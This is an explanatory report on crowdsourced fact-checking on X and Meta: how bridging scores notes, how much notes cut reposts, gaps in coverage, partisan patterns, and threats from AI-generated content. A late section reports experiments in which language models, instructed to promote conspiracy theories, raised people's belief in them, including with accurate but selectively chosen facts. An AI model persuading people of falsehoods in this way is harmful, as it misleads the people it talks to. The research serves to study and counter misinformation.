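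At first, only other contributors see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive a status, and the system ignores raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. X shows the note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. X's staff cannot edit notes, and X does not remove a post just because it has a note.

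Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which the company announced in March 2025 as an alternative to outside fact-checking organisations. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI accounts have also written notes on X since late 2025, but that people still rate the notes. A later section covers these accounts.

### How bridging separates helpful notes from partisan ones

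The core of X's system is a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, a starting point that is the same for every rating.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who tend to rate notes generously.
- i_n is the note intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint.
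- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Contributors don't have to state their politics. The model places them on an axis by finding the values that best reproduce their ratings, so people who rate the same notes similarly end up close together. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared these positions with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the axis broadly matches the left-right divide.

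In the core model, a note qualifies for display if its intercept is at least 0.40, according to Bertani and colleagues. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and one in between needs more ratings. X's full system adds other models and checks, so a note that reaches 0.40 may still not appear.

To see why X uses the note intercept instead of the average rating, suppose eight left-leaning and two right-leaning people rate two notes:

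| | Average from 8 left-leaning raters | Average from 2 right-leaning raters | Average of all 10 ratings | Side-neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both notes average 0.8, but note B does so only because it had four times as many raters from the side that liked it as from the other side. The side-neutral score gives each side equal weight, so note B gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

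The model does much the same thing. In a simplified example, left-leaning raters are at +1 and right-leaning raters at −1, every rater intercept is 0, and the overall mean is 0.3. Note A's ratings then fit an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0. Note B's ratings fit an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5, which predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning raters. Only note A's intercept passes the threshold of 0.40.

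A harder case is a note that ten left-leaning people rate as helpful and nobody on the right has rated, because it could be a good note or a partisan one. In this simplified model, the note's intercept and factor must add up to about 0.7 to predict ratings of 1, but any split between them would fit equally well. The model settles the split by penalising large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the intercept but only 0.03 times the square of the factor, so the total penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept. This gives the note a factor of about 0.58 and an intercept of about 0.12, which is far below the threshold. In effect, the model treats one-sided support as partisan until people on the other side also rate the note helpful.

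This rule makes it harder for one side to push its notes through, but it measures agreement, not truth. An accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it. (The next section covers the many misleading posts that never get a public note, as well as attempts to manipulate the ratings.)

### Less polarised rating, but only one axis

X introduced bridging on 28 February 2022. Before then, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, so a note that nine left-leaning users rated positively and one right-leaning user rated negatively would have passed. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

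After the change, contributors became more critical of each other, but their criticism followed political lines less closely. The researchers built a network of who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. The share of relationships that were negative rose from 32% to 39%, but a measure of how cleanly the network split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

The new algorithm may have caused this, since X told contributors that one-sided support would no longer be enough. However, many other things about the platform changed, and the number of people rating notes roughly doubled. The arrival of newcomers cannot explain the whole result, because the same pattern appeared among contributors active in both periods. Negative ratings may have increased for a less encouraging reason. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match notes' eventual status,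 and it is easier to spot one obvious flaw than to confirm that a note's sources support it.

It is less clear that the notes themselves improved. Bertani and colleagues had ten outsiders judge each note in a random sample of 80 from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Bridging also left more notes without a decision than the majority rule did.

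A single left–right axis may be too simple. Two conservatives can have similar politics but disagree about whether to trust public health agencies. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed across a real divide, but a model with only that axis does not capture it.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by fitting the core model to X's public data, which included 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They checked how well versions with different numbers of axes predicted ratings they had held back. One axis reduced the prediction error by 18% compared with a model that had none. A second axis reduced the remaining error by 6%, but a third reduced it by only 0.3%.

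They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it. The evidence that a second axis exists is stronger than the evidence that it measures trust in institutions. Raters' positions on the axis, estimated only from their ratings on other topics, helped predict how they would rate notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, so the axis doesn't just reflect which topics people rated. But nobody measured the raters' trust in institutions directly.

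X is much less likely to show notes that divide raters on this second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% of those that were most divisive. The most divisive notes have low intercepts whether the model uses one axis or two, so a two-axis model would not necessarily lead X to show them. Some may simply be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement on both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which would be looser.

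### How much less people repost

X doesn't display notes at random, so researchers have to estimate how far a post would have spread without one. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They started with 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 on which contributors had proposed notes. They matched posts whose notes appeared publicly with similar posts whose notes didn't, then compared how reposting changed in each group.

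This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for posts getting fewer reposts as they age. Suppose each group gets 100 reposts an hour before the note appears. Afterwards, the posts without a note fall to 50 an hour and the posts with one fall to 20. Reposts of the posts with a note fell by 80%, but they would probably have fallen to 50 an hour anyway, so the estimated effect of the note is the drop from 50 to 20, or 60%.

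In the real data, notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour and grew to 67.4% by the twelfth. It may have grown because each person who decides not to repost also keeps the post from some of their followers, who then can't repost it either. X's recommendation algorithm does not penalise posts for having notes, so the initial drop probably comes from users' decisions.

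Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts. They compared each post that had a public note with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other posts that had spread in nearly the same way until the note appeared. Once they had a note, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts than their controls. They also received fewer likes, replies and views.

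The two estimates need not conflict, because the studies used different posts and comparison methods, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective in the months after the launch. Neither study is a randomised experiment, so something other than the notes could have reduced sharing. For example, a news article debunking a claim could both help contributors agree on a note and stop people from reposting the claim. Chuai and colleagues found that noted and unnoted posts had followed similar trends before the notes appeared, which makes such explanations less likely. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that notes substantially reduce later sharing, though the size of the effect is less certain.

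Chuai and colleagues looked at who reposted a random subset of about 3,100 posts. Notes reduced reposts by 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning ones, which is an unusually encouraging result. Given the precision of these estimates, a difference of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely. The Twitter trial of accuracy prompts, by contrast, could have missed quite large party differences. But the two groups may have been reposting different false posts, so this doesn't show that they would respond equally to the same note.

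Notes had less effect on posts about politics or health than on other posts, and less on posts from verified accounts or accounts with many followers. Notes reduced reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the post's author, compared with 58.6% among people who had. A note may therefore do less to stop a false claim by a politician or celebrity with a loyal audience.

### Why delay limits the total effect

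These large reductions apply only to the reposts that would have come after the note appeared. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a note reduces reposts by only 11.6%. The two figures show how late notes arrive:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction among those reposts

11.6% = share still to come × 46.1%

The share still to come is therefore about 25%. In other words, roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

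| | Reduction after the note | Total reduction | Implied share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% over the post's life | 25% |
| Chuai and colleagues | 61.2% | 14.9% over 36 hours | 24% |

Two studies with different methods both suggest that about a quarter of a typical post's reposts come after its note appears, so even a note that stopped all further sharing would prevent only about that share. The estimates are rough, because they are inferred from published percentages that average over posts that spread at different speeds.

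In the study by Chuai and colleagues, posts typically got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%, but even the fastest note in their data took about an hour and a quarter. Notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post had no detectable effect on total reposts.

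The average noted post got 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, a reduction of about 19%. Widely shared posts count for more in this figure than in the 14.9% average, so the larger reduction suggests that notes prevented a larger share of reposts on those posts. For comparison, Chuai and colleagues cite internal Meta data suggesting that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%.

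X has tried to address complaints about delay. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced in November 2025 a pilot of a new way to score notes. To decide faster, the system must either find raters from both sides sooner or accept less evidence that they agree.

### Authors who delete their posts

Notes can also lead authors to delete their own posts. Researchers can test this by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for public display. A note that scores 0.41 is probably about as good as one that scores 0.38, but only the first qualifies for display. If deletions jump at the threshold, the public note is the most likely reason. Comparing all posts with and without public notes would be misleading, because posts that get notes may contain more blatant falsehoods, which their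 authors might delete anyway.

A team from the universities of Rochester, Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Virginia used this approach on 264,600 posts. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that users were 32% more likely to delete their posts when the notes were public. Chuai and colleagues also found a jump in deletions at the threshold. They report a 94.3% increase in the odds of deletion, which is a smaller percentage increase in the probability of deletion.

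The odds are the number of deleted posts divided by the number of remaining ones. If authors delete 10 of every 100 posts without a public note, the odds are 10 to 90. Raising those odds by 94.3% means about 18 deletions per 100 posts, which is 78% more, not 94%. The two studies would agree exactly only if authors deleted about half of the posts without a public note, which seems high. The estimates therefore probably differ, though both studies found a considerable increase.

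X does not seem to be taking these posts down. Chuai and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in posts that became unavailable because X suspended the account or the author made it private. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a summary from the association that published the 32% study, attributes the deletions to reputational pressure. This fits the results, but an author could also delete a post because the note convinced them it was wrong. Both studies mainly describe posts whose notes only just passed or failed, so a note with overwhelming support could have a different effect.

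### Do people trust notes more than plain flags?

Supporters of Community Notes hope that corrections from fellow users will persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) tested this on 1,810 Americans, who saw 18 misleading and 18 accurate posts. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a plain flag from expert fact-checkers, some with one from community fact-checkers, and some with a real community note that explained the problem. A control group saw no fact-checks.

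The table puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows show how much more misleading people rated the misleading posts than the control group did.

| | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Effect on Biden supporters | +8.5 | +6.4 | +11.0 |
| Effect on Trump supporters | +5.5 | +5.5 | +8.1 |

People trusted the notes most, which Drolsbach and colleagues attribute to the explanations in them. Community authorship apparently wasn't the reason, since people trusted a community flag without an explanation slightly less than an expert flag without one. The experiment did not include explanations from experts, so we can't tell whether the same text would have worked as well, or better, under a professional's name. *Trust the crowd* compared crowdsourced and expert fact-checks of claims about homelessness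 and found them equally effective at reducing confidence in misinformation.

Notes also did not close the gap in trust between the parties. On average, Biden supporters rated their trust in the notes at 68 and Trump supporters at 58. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust in both groups, but least among Trump supporters who saw a correction to a post that suited their politics. Their trust rose by 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 points among Biden supporters who saw corrections to posts that suited theirs.

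The test was also simpler than real life. In the fact-check groups, every misleading post had a flag or note and no accurate post did, so a post without one was reliably accurate, which isn't the case on X.

In the survey, notes changed Biden supporters' judgements somewhat more, but in the repost data they had practically the same effect on left- and right-leaning users. One possible explanation is that some people who doubt a note still don't want to repost the post, because their followers will see the note too.

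## What crowds leave unchecked, and whether checking is even-handed

A note shown on a post cuts its later reposts by roughly half, but X never shows most of the notes that contributors write. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed only 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared, so about 7% appeared and stayed. The proportion doesn't seem to have risen since. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, ran X's published code on ratings up to December 2025. Of more than 2.2 million notes, 152,565 qualified for display, again about 7%.

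This figure counts notes, so it doesn't measure the share of false posts that get a correction. Contributors often write several notes about one post, some notes are wrong, and some argue that a post isn't misleading at all. In Chuai and colleagues' data, X displayed a note on 35,265 of the 233,908 posts for which someone had proposed one, or 15%. Neither figure includes falsehoods that nobody wrote a note about. To measure coverage, researchers have to start with a list of false posts and then look for notes.

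### False posts without notes

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, reported that 93.1% of the posts it identified on X with false claims about the US midterm elections had no Community Note. Only 13 had one, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. These figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. One post falsely claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

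EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP's report did not give the sample size, dates or method. This makes the 93.1% hard to interpret. If NewsGuard looked for the most popular posts making each claim, the figure describes the posts that most needed a note. If it also included obscure posts, contributors may never have seen many of those.

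The 93% figure also seems to describe posts, although NewsGuard's statement refers to claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 viral falsehoods went unflagged. If that means none of the sampled posts about those 23 had a note, then 85% of the claims went uncorrected and all 13 notes were on posts about the other four.

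Many falsehoods on X go without a visible note partly because raters do not reach the agreement that X's bridging formula requires, even when a contributor has written an accurate correction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that X sued in 2023, examined misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which contributors had written accurate notes. CCDH (2024) found that X never showed 74% of these notes to ordinary users. Of the 283 posts in the sample, 209 displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024).

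Claims that are easy to check can also go without a displayed note. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a viral 2026 rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. X displayed none of the fifty notes that contributors proposed.

Coverage is also poor in emergencies, when people have little time to agree. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a study for the research organisation ISD, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined widely shared falsehoods about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. They also found that about half of the notes on X dealt with "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, though they checked only 50 notes by hand.

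Europe has similar gaps. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* used a database to which more than 40 fact-checking organisations could contribute around the 2024 European Parliament election. Most of the content they had reviewed went uncorrected on X, and coverage looked inadequate in at least some countries.

### Meta's change from professionals to users

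Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", which fact-checkers deny. The programme continues elsewhere, and AFP still works for it in 26 languages. But in September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. It has not said when it will replace them. According to the Straits Times report, Meta's Oversight Board considers notes an inadequate replacement.

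Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested whether users correct the same posts as professional fact-checkers. The analysis, published by Indicator, covered posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a Community Note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines, nicotine pouches and voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election.

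Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labelled under the old US programme, and that its system needs time to establish itself. Meta can be right about the volume even though users miss most of what AFP checks, because users and professionals choose different posts. The 3% figure also depends on starting with the posts AFP checked. If Mantzarlis had started with the posts that users corrected, AFP would probably have covered very few of them. Still, the result is good evidence that notes have not replaced AFP's work on health and elections.

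The number of notes is also a poor measure of how much false content Meta's users correct. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. A language model sorted them by subject, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its answers in a sample checked by hand. About a quarter of the notes concerned US politics. Many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

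Users corrected a few false posts by politicians before the midterms. Meta used to forbid its professional fact-checkers from flagging such posts.

Outsiders can't properly audit Meta's system because Meta publishes much less data than X does. Its public page links to only about 40 recent notes, and Mantzarlis had to collect the rest from a data feed behind that page. A Meta executive claimed in September 2025 that the company had published 6% of the notes users had written, but researchers can't check this.

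| Where researchers looked | Posts they started with | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| X, NewsGuard's 2026 audit | False posts about the US midterms | 6.9% |
| X, de la Fuente and colleagues | Widely shared falsehoods about two hurricanes | 10% |
| X, Mantzarlis | Posts debunked by AFP's US bureau | 20.5% |
| X, CCDH | Misleading election posts with an accurate note proposed | 26% |
| Instagram, Mantzarlis | Posts debunked by AFP's US bureau | 3.0% |

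These percentages can't be averaged because each audit chose its posts differently. But even in CCDH's sample, where contributors had already written accurate notes, most posts displayed none.

Crowds also depend on the work of professional fact-checkers. De la Fuente and colleagues report that the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita found fact-checkers were the third most common source in notes on X. Notes that linked to a fact-checker appeared 90 minutes earlier on average. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, contributors may have fewer fact-checks to cite, which could make their notes slower or less convincing.

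### Whose posts get flagged

Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that contributors on X flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They counted notes that raters with different viewpoints had found helpful, so Democratic raters probably didn't simply outvote Republican ones. They also found no large surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference.

Professional fact-checking is similarly lopsided. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates Republican statements false at about three times the rate of Democratic ones, according to research that Chuai and colleagues cite.

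Unequal flagging could still come from what people choose to check. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, studied the early version of Community Notes. Users were more likely to write negative notes about posts from the other political side, and they also judged that side's notes more harshly. Partisanship predicted these judgements much better than the content of the posts and notes did.

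Bridging cannot fully correct for this, because the algorithm can only choose among the notes contributors propose. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each write 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors propose a note on 300 of the Republican posts but only 150 of the Democratic ones. If X displays 10% of the proposed notes for each party, it will flag 30 Republican posts and 15 Democratic ones. Every displayed note could be accurate and have support from both sides, and the two-to-one ratio would come entirely from which posts contributors proposed notes on.

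Some evidence suggests that the partisan imbalance depends on who chooses the posts. X also lets users request a note on a post. Requesters disproportionately choose posts by Democrats, while contributors more often write notes on posts by Republicans. Chuai and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the imbalance reflects selection and how much the misinformation in circulation.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to examine everything people share, not just the posts that others flag. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study in *Nature* of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far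 more links to low-quality news sites. This was true whether professionals, politically balanced groups of ordinary people or groups of only Republicans judged the sites' quality.

Seven other datasets, together covering 16 countries, showed a similar relationship between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. A neutral rule can therefore punish the two sides unequally. If every link to a low-quality site carried the same small risk of suspension, the group that shared more such links would have more accounts suspended.

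Mosleh and colleagues provide good evidence that unequal sanctions are not enough to establish political bias, but they do not prove that Twitter enforced its rules neutrally. Users may have lost their accounts for reasons unrelated to misinformation, and the company could have been biased even though the groups behaved differently. The researchers also judged whole websites instead of individual claims. The American flagging gap probably reflects a real difference in what people share, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

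### Disappearing notes and very active raters

X keeps counting ratings after a note appears, so a note can lose its "helpful" status and disappear. X normally stops rescoring a note after two weeks. The odds of a note disappearing were about 17% to 22% higher for posts about politics or health and for posts by verified accounts.

Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note first appeared. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that later disappeared. But contributors who usually disagreed with the note's author became more negative. Although they supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, bridging gives their opinions extra weight.

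When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without these opponents' ratings, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, causes notes to disappear. There is strong evidence that opponents help to remove notes but weaker evidence that they do so unfairly, because excluding critics' ratings would raise a note's score even if the critics had spotted a real mistake. Opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which is more consistent with partisanship, but the data can't separate personal bias from honest disagreement or an organised campaign.

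Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts by left-leaning authors than by right-leaning ones. This could make the flagging gap between the parties look larger, but it is unlikely to explain much of it. If 35% of the notes on Democrats' posts and 25% of those on Republicans' posts disappeared, the ratio of flagged Republican to Democratic posts would rise by about 15%. Renault and colleagues found a ratio 130% above parity.

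Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of all ratings. The most active raters also split more clearly into two political camps, and the most active tenth leaned towards Republicans overall.

The researchers inferred each person's politics from whether the notes they supported corrected Republicans or Democrats, on a scale from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). The average was −0.08, slightly on the Democratic side, but 0 isn't necessarily neutral on this scale. An impartial person who approved only accurate notes, 70 correcting Republicans and 30 correcting Democrats, would score (30 − 70) / 100 = −0.4. The score therefore reflects both a person's politics and how often each party's posts need correcting.

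Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without its ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for display, 4,587 (3%) no longer did, which is a large effect for ten people. Their ratings had been helping to keep those notes visible, and without them the algorithm no longer had enough evidence of agreement. This doesn't mean that the ten could remove the notes if they wanted to. The researchers also did not compare this with removing the same number of ratings at random, which might have hidden many notes too.

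Another simulation, cited by Nudo and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of the risk. In that simulation, which used invented data, a small minority of hostile raters could suppress reliable notes. Platforms could look for coordinated rating or give less weight to ratings from very active people. But those people also help accurate notes appear, and many proposed notes already receive few or no ratings.

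### Trust in fact-checkers and notes

In a 2019 US survey by the Pew Research Center, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Labels from professional fact-checkers still reduce belief in the claims they mark, even among people who distrust fact-checkers, but this distrust makes it politically easier for a platform to drop the labels.

Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2020), in *How Politics Shape Views Toward Fact-Checking*, surveyed about 6,000 people in six European countries. Acceptance of fact-checking was higher in Sweden and Germany than in Italy, Spain, France and Poland. Attitudes were related to people's position on the left–right scale, but also to dissatisfaction with democracy and dislike of the European Union. A European platform that balanced its checkers only between left and right could therefore still lose the trust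 of people who are hostile to institutions in general.

Both surveys took place before Community Notes existed. De la Fuente and colleagues report that notes now appear to be widely trusted across the political spectrum, and attribute this to the notes' explanations and to wording that presents them as context added by readers. The American experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues partly supports this, although Trump supporters trusted the notes less than Biden supporters did.

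De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that this trust in notes could fall if a platform corrected controversial claims more often. This is plausible because the current rule hides most notes that one side dislikes, so users seldom see a correction that would anger them. A platform could test the idea by lowering the threshold for a random group of users and measuring whether their trust in notes falls.

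## Tests against AI-generated falsehoods

Volunteers and professional fact-checkers leave most false posts uncorrected, and AI now lets anyone produce more of them at almost no cost. AI may also make false arguments more persuasive, and it makes fake images, audio and video more realistic. These are separate problems. People can write a good correction for one persuasive lie but not for ten thousand, and advice to look for deformed hands stops working once AI draws hands well.

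AI-generated content also isn't necessarily false. A campaign can illustrate a correct unemployment figure with an AI-made picture of a factory, and a false rumour about this week's storm can come with a real photograph of an old flood. Being able to spot every AI image therefore wouldn't show someone which claim to believe.

### Volume: advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political advertising gives some idea of how fast AI content is growing. In May 2026, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put spending on ads made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million or more. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reported 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the group's October count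 of 220 ads and at least $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Many of these undisclosed videos may have been legal. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state rules for many of the missing disclosures. More than 30 states had some law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes disclaimers as the most common requirement.

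The Wesleyan researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, so they regard their totals as undercounts. Because searching for disclaimers favors ads that have them, the true share without disclosure could be higher than 70%. The figures show that AI content has become common in American campaigns, but they include both true and false ads, so they don't measure how much false content AI has added.

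### Persuasion: arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether LLMs are as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

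| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as they lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no clear difference. Telling the model to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at misleading people, partly because it then often failed to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build models that are harder to misuse this way, but someone who wants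 to mislead people can choose a different model.

Accurate statements can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations where the standard GPT-4o was most accurate, its arguments for the theories still raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and a fact-checker who examines one statement at a time would find little to flag.

Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard an AI argue for a theory then learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed everything they had just heard, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

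False beliefs also seemed less likely to spread than to form. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Among those who heard arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard arguments for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and the increase was not statistically significant with any model. Nobody published anything, so this is evidence only about intentions.

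Political identification and conservatism were not reliably associated with how much the AI changed people's beliefs, but people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions.

These experiments don't show that AI is more persuasive than a human writer, because no humans argued the same cases. They also tested long conversations, not posts in a feed. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study that offers some evidence on short texts. People in that study were worse at identifying false tweets, but better at recognising true ones, when an AI model rather than a human had written them.

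### Realism: can people recognise synthetic media?

Without help, people are often poor at recognizing AI-made content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of such content. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance, with accuracy ranging from 28% to 67%. Warnings can help a lot. In one study, people identified an AI chatbot 85% of the time when they knew they might be talking to one, and 52% of the time when they did not. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that untrained people tend to perform near chance at spotting high-quality fake faces.

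Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested recent video generators in *DF26*. They estimate that 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. The clips came from two existing collections of deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media of people) and a new set, DF26, of people apparently speaking in public.

| Clips | Real clips judged real | Fake clips judged real | d' |
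|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 75.5% | 25.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 30.2% | 1.13 |
| DF26, all generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 0.77 |
| DF26, hardest generator | 76.0% | 74.8% | 0.04 |

The d' values are approximate because they come from pooled percentages. Participants caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and called 24% of the real clips fake. If they had no ability to tell the difference, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes, so Shykula and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling the 52.6% average barely above chance. That description does fit the hardest generator, LTX 2.3 when it animates a still from a real video, although the result for it comes from only 107 answers.

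Sound and context might have helped participants, but they also knew that some clips were fake, which people scrolling through a feed usually don't know. Results also vary with the material. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly judged 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both kinds, so their confidence was a poor guide to which videos were fake.

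### Discrediting AI in advance, or correcting the content afterwards

Spearing and colleagues compared several defences in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article, based on text from ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone (trickle-down economics), except for a control group, which read something harmless. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

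Some participants first read a passage that discredited AI as a source by explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and invent evidence. Others saw ChatGPT's own brief disclaimer, after the article, that it can make mistakes. In the second experiment, some participants read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

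| Defence | Reduction in the article's influence (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | 0.07 | No |
| Discrediting AI in advance (first experiment) | 0.07 | No |
| Discrediting AI in advance (second experiment) | 0.25 | No |
| Correction afterwards (second experiment) | 0.36 | Yes |
| Discrediting and correction (second experiment) | 0.65 | Yes |

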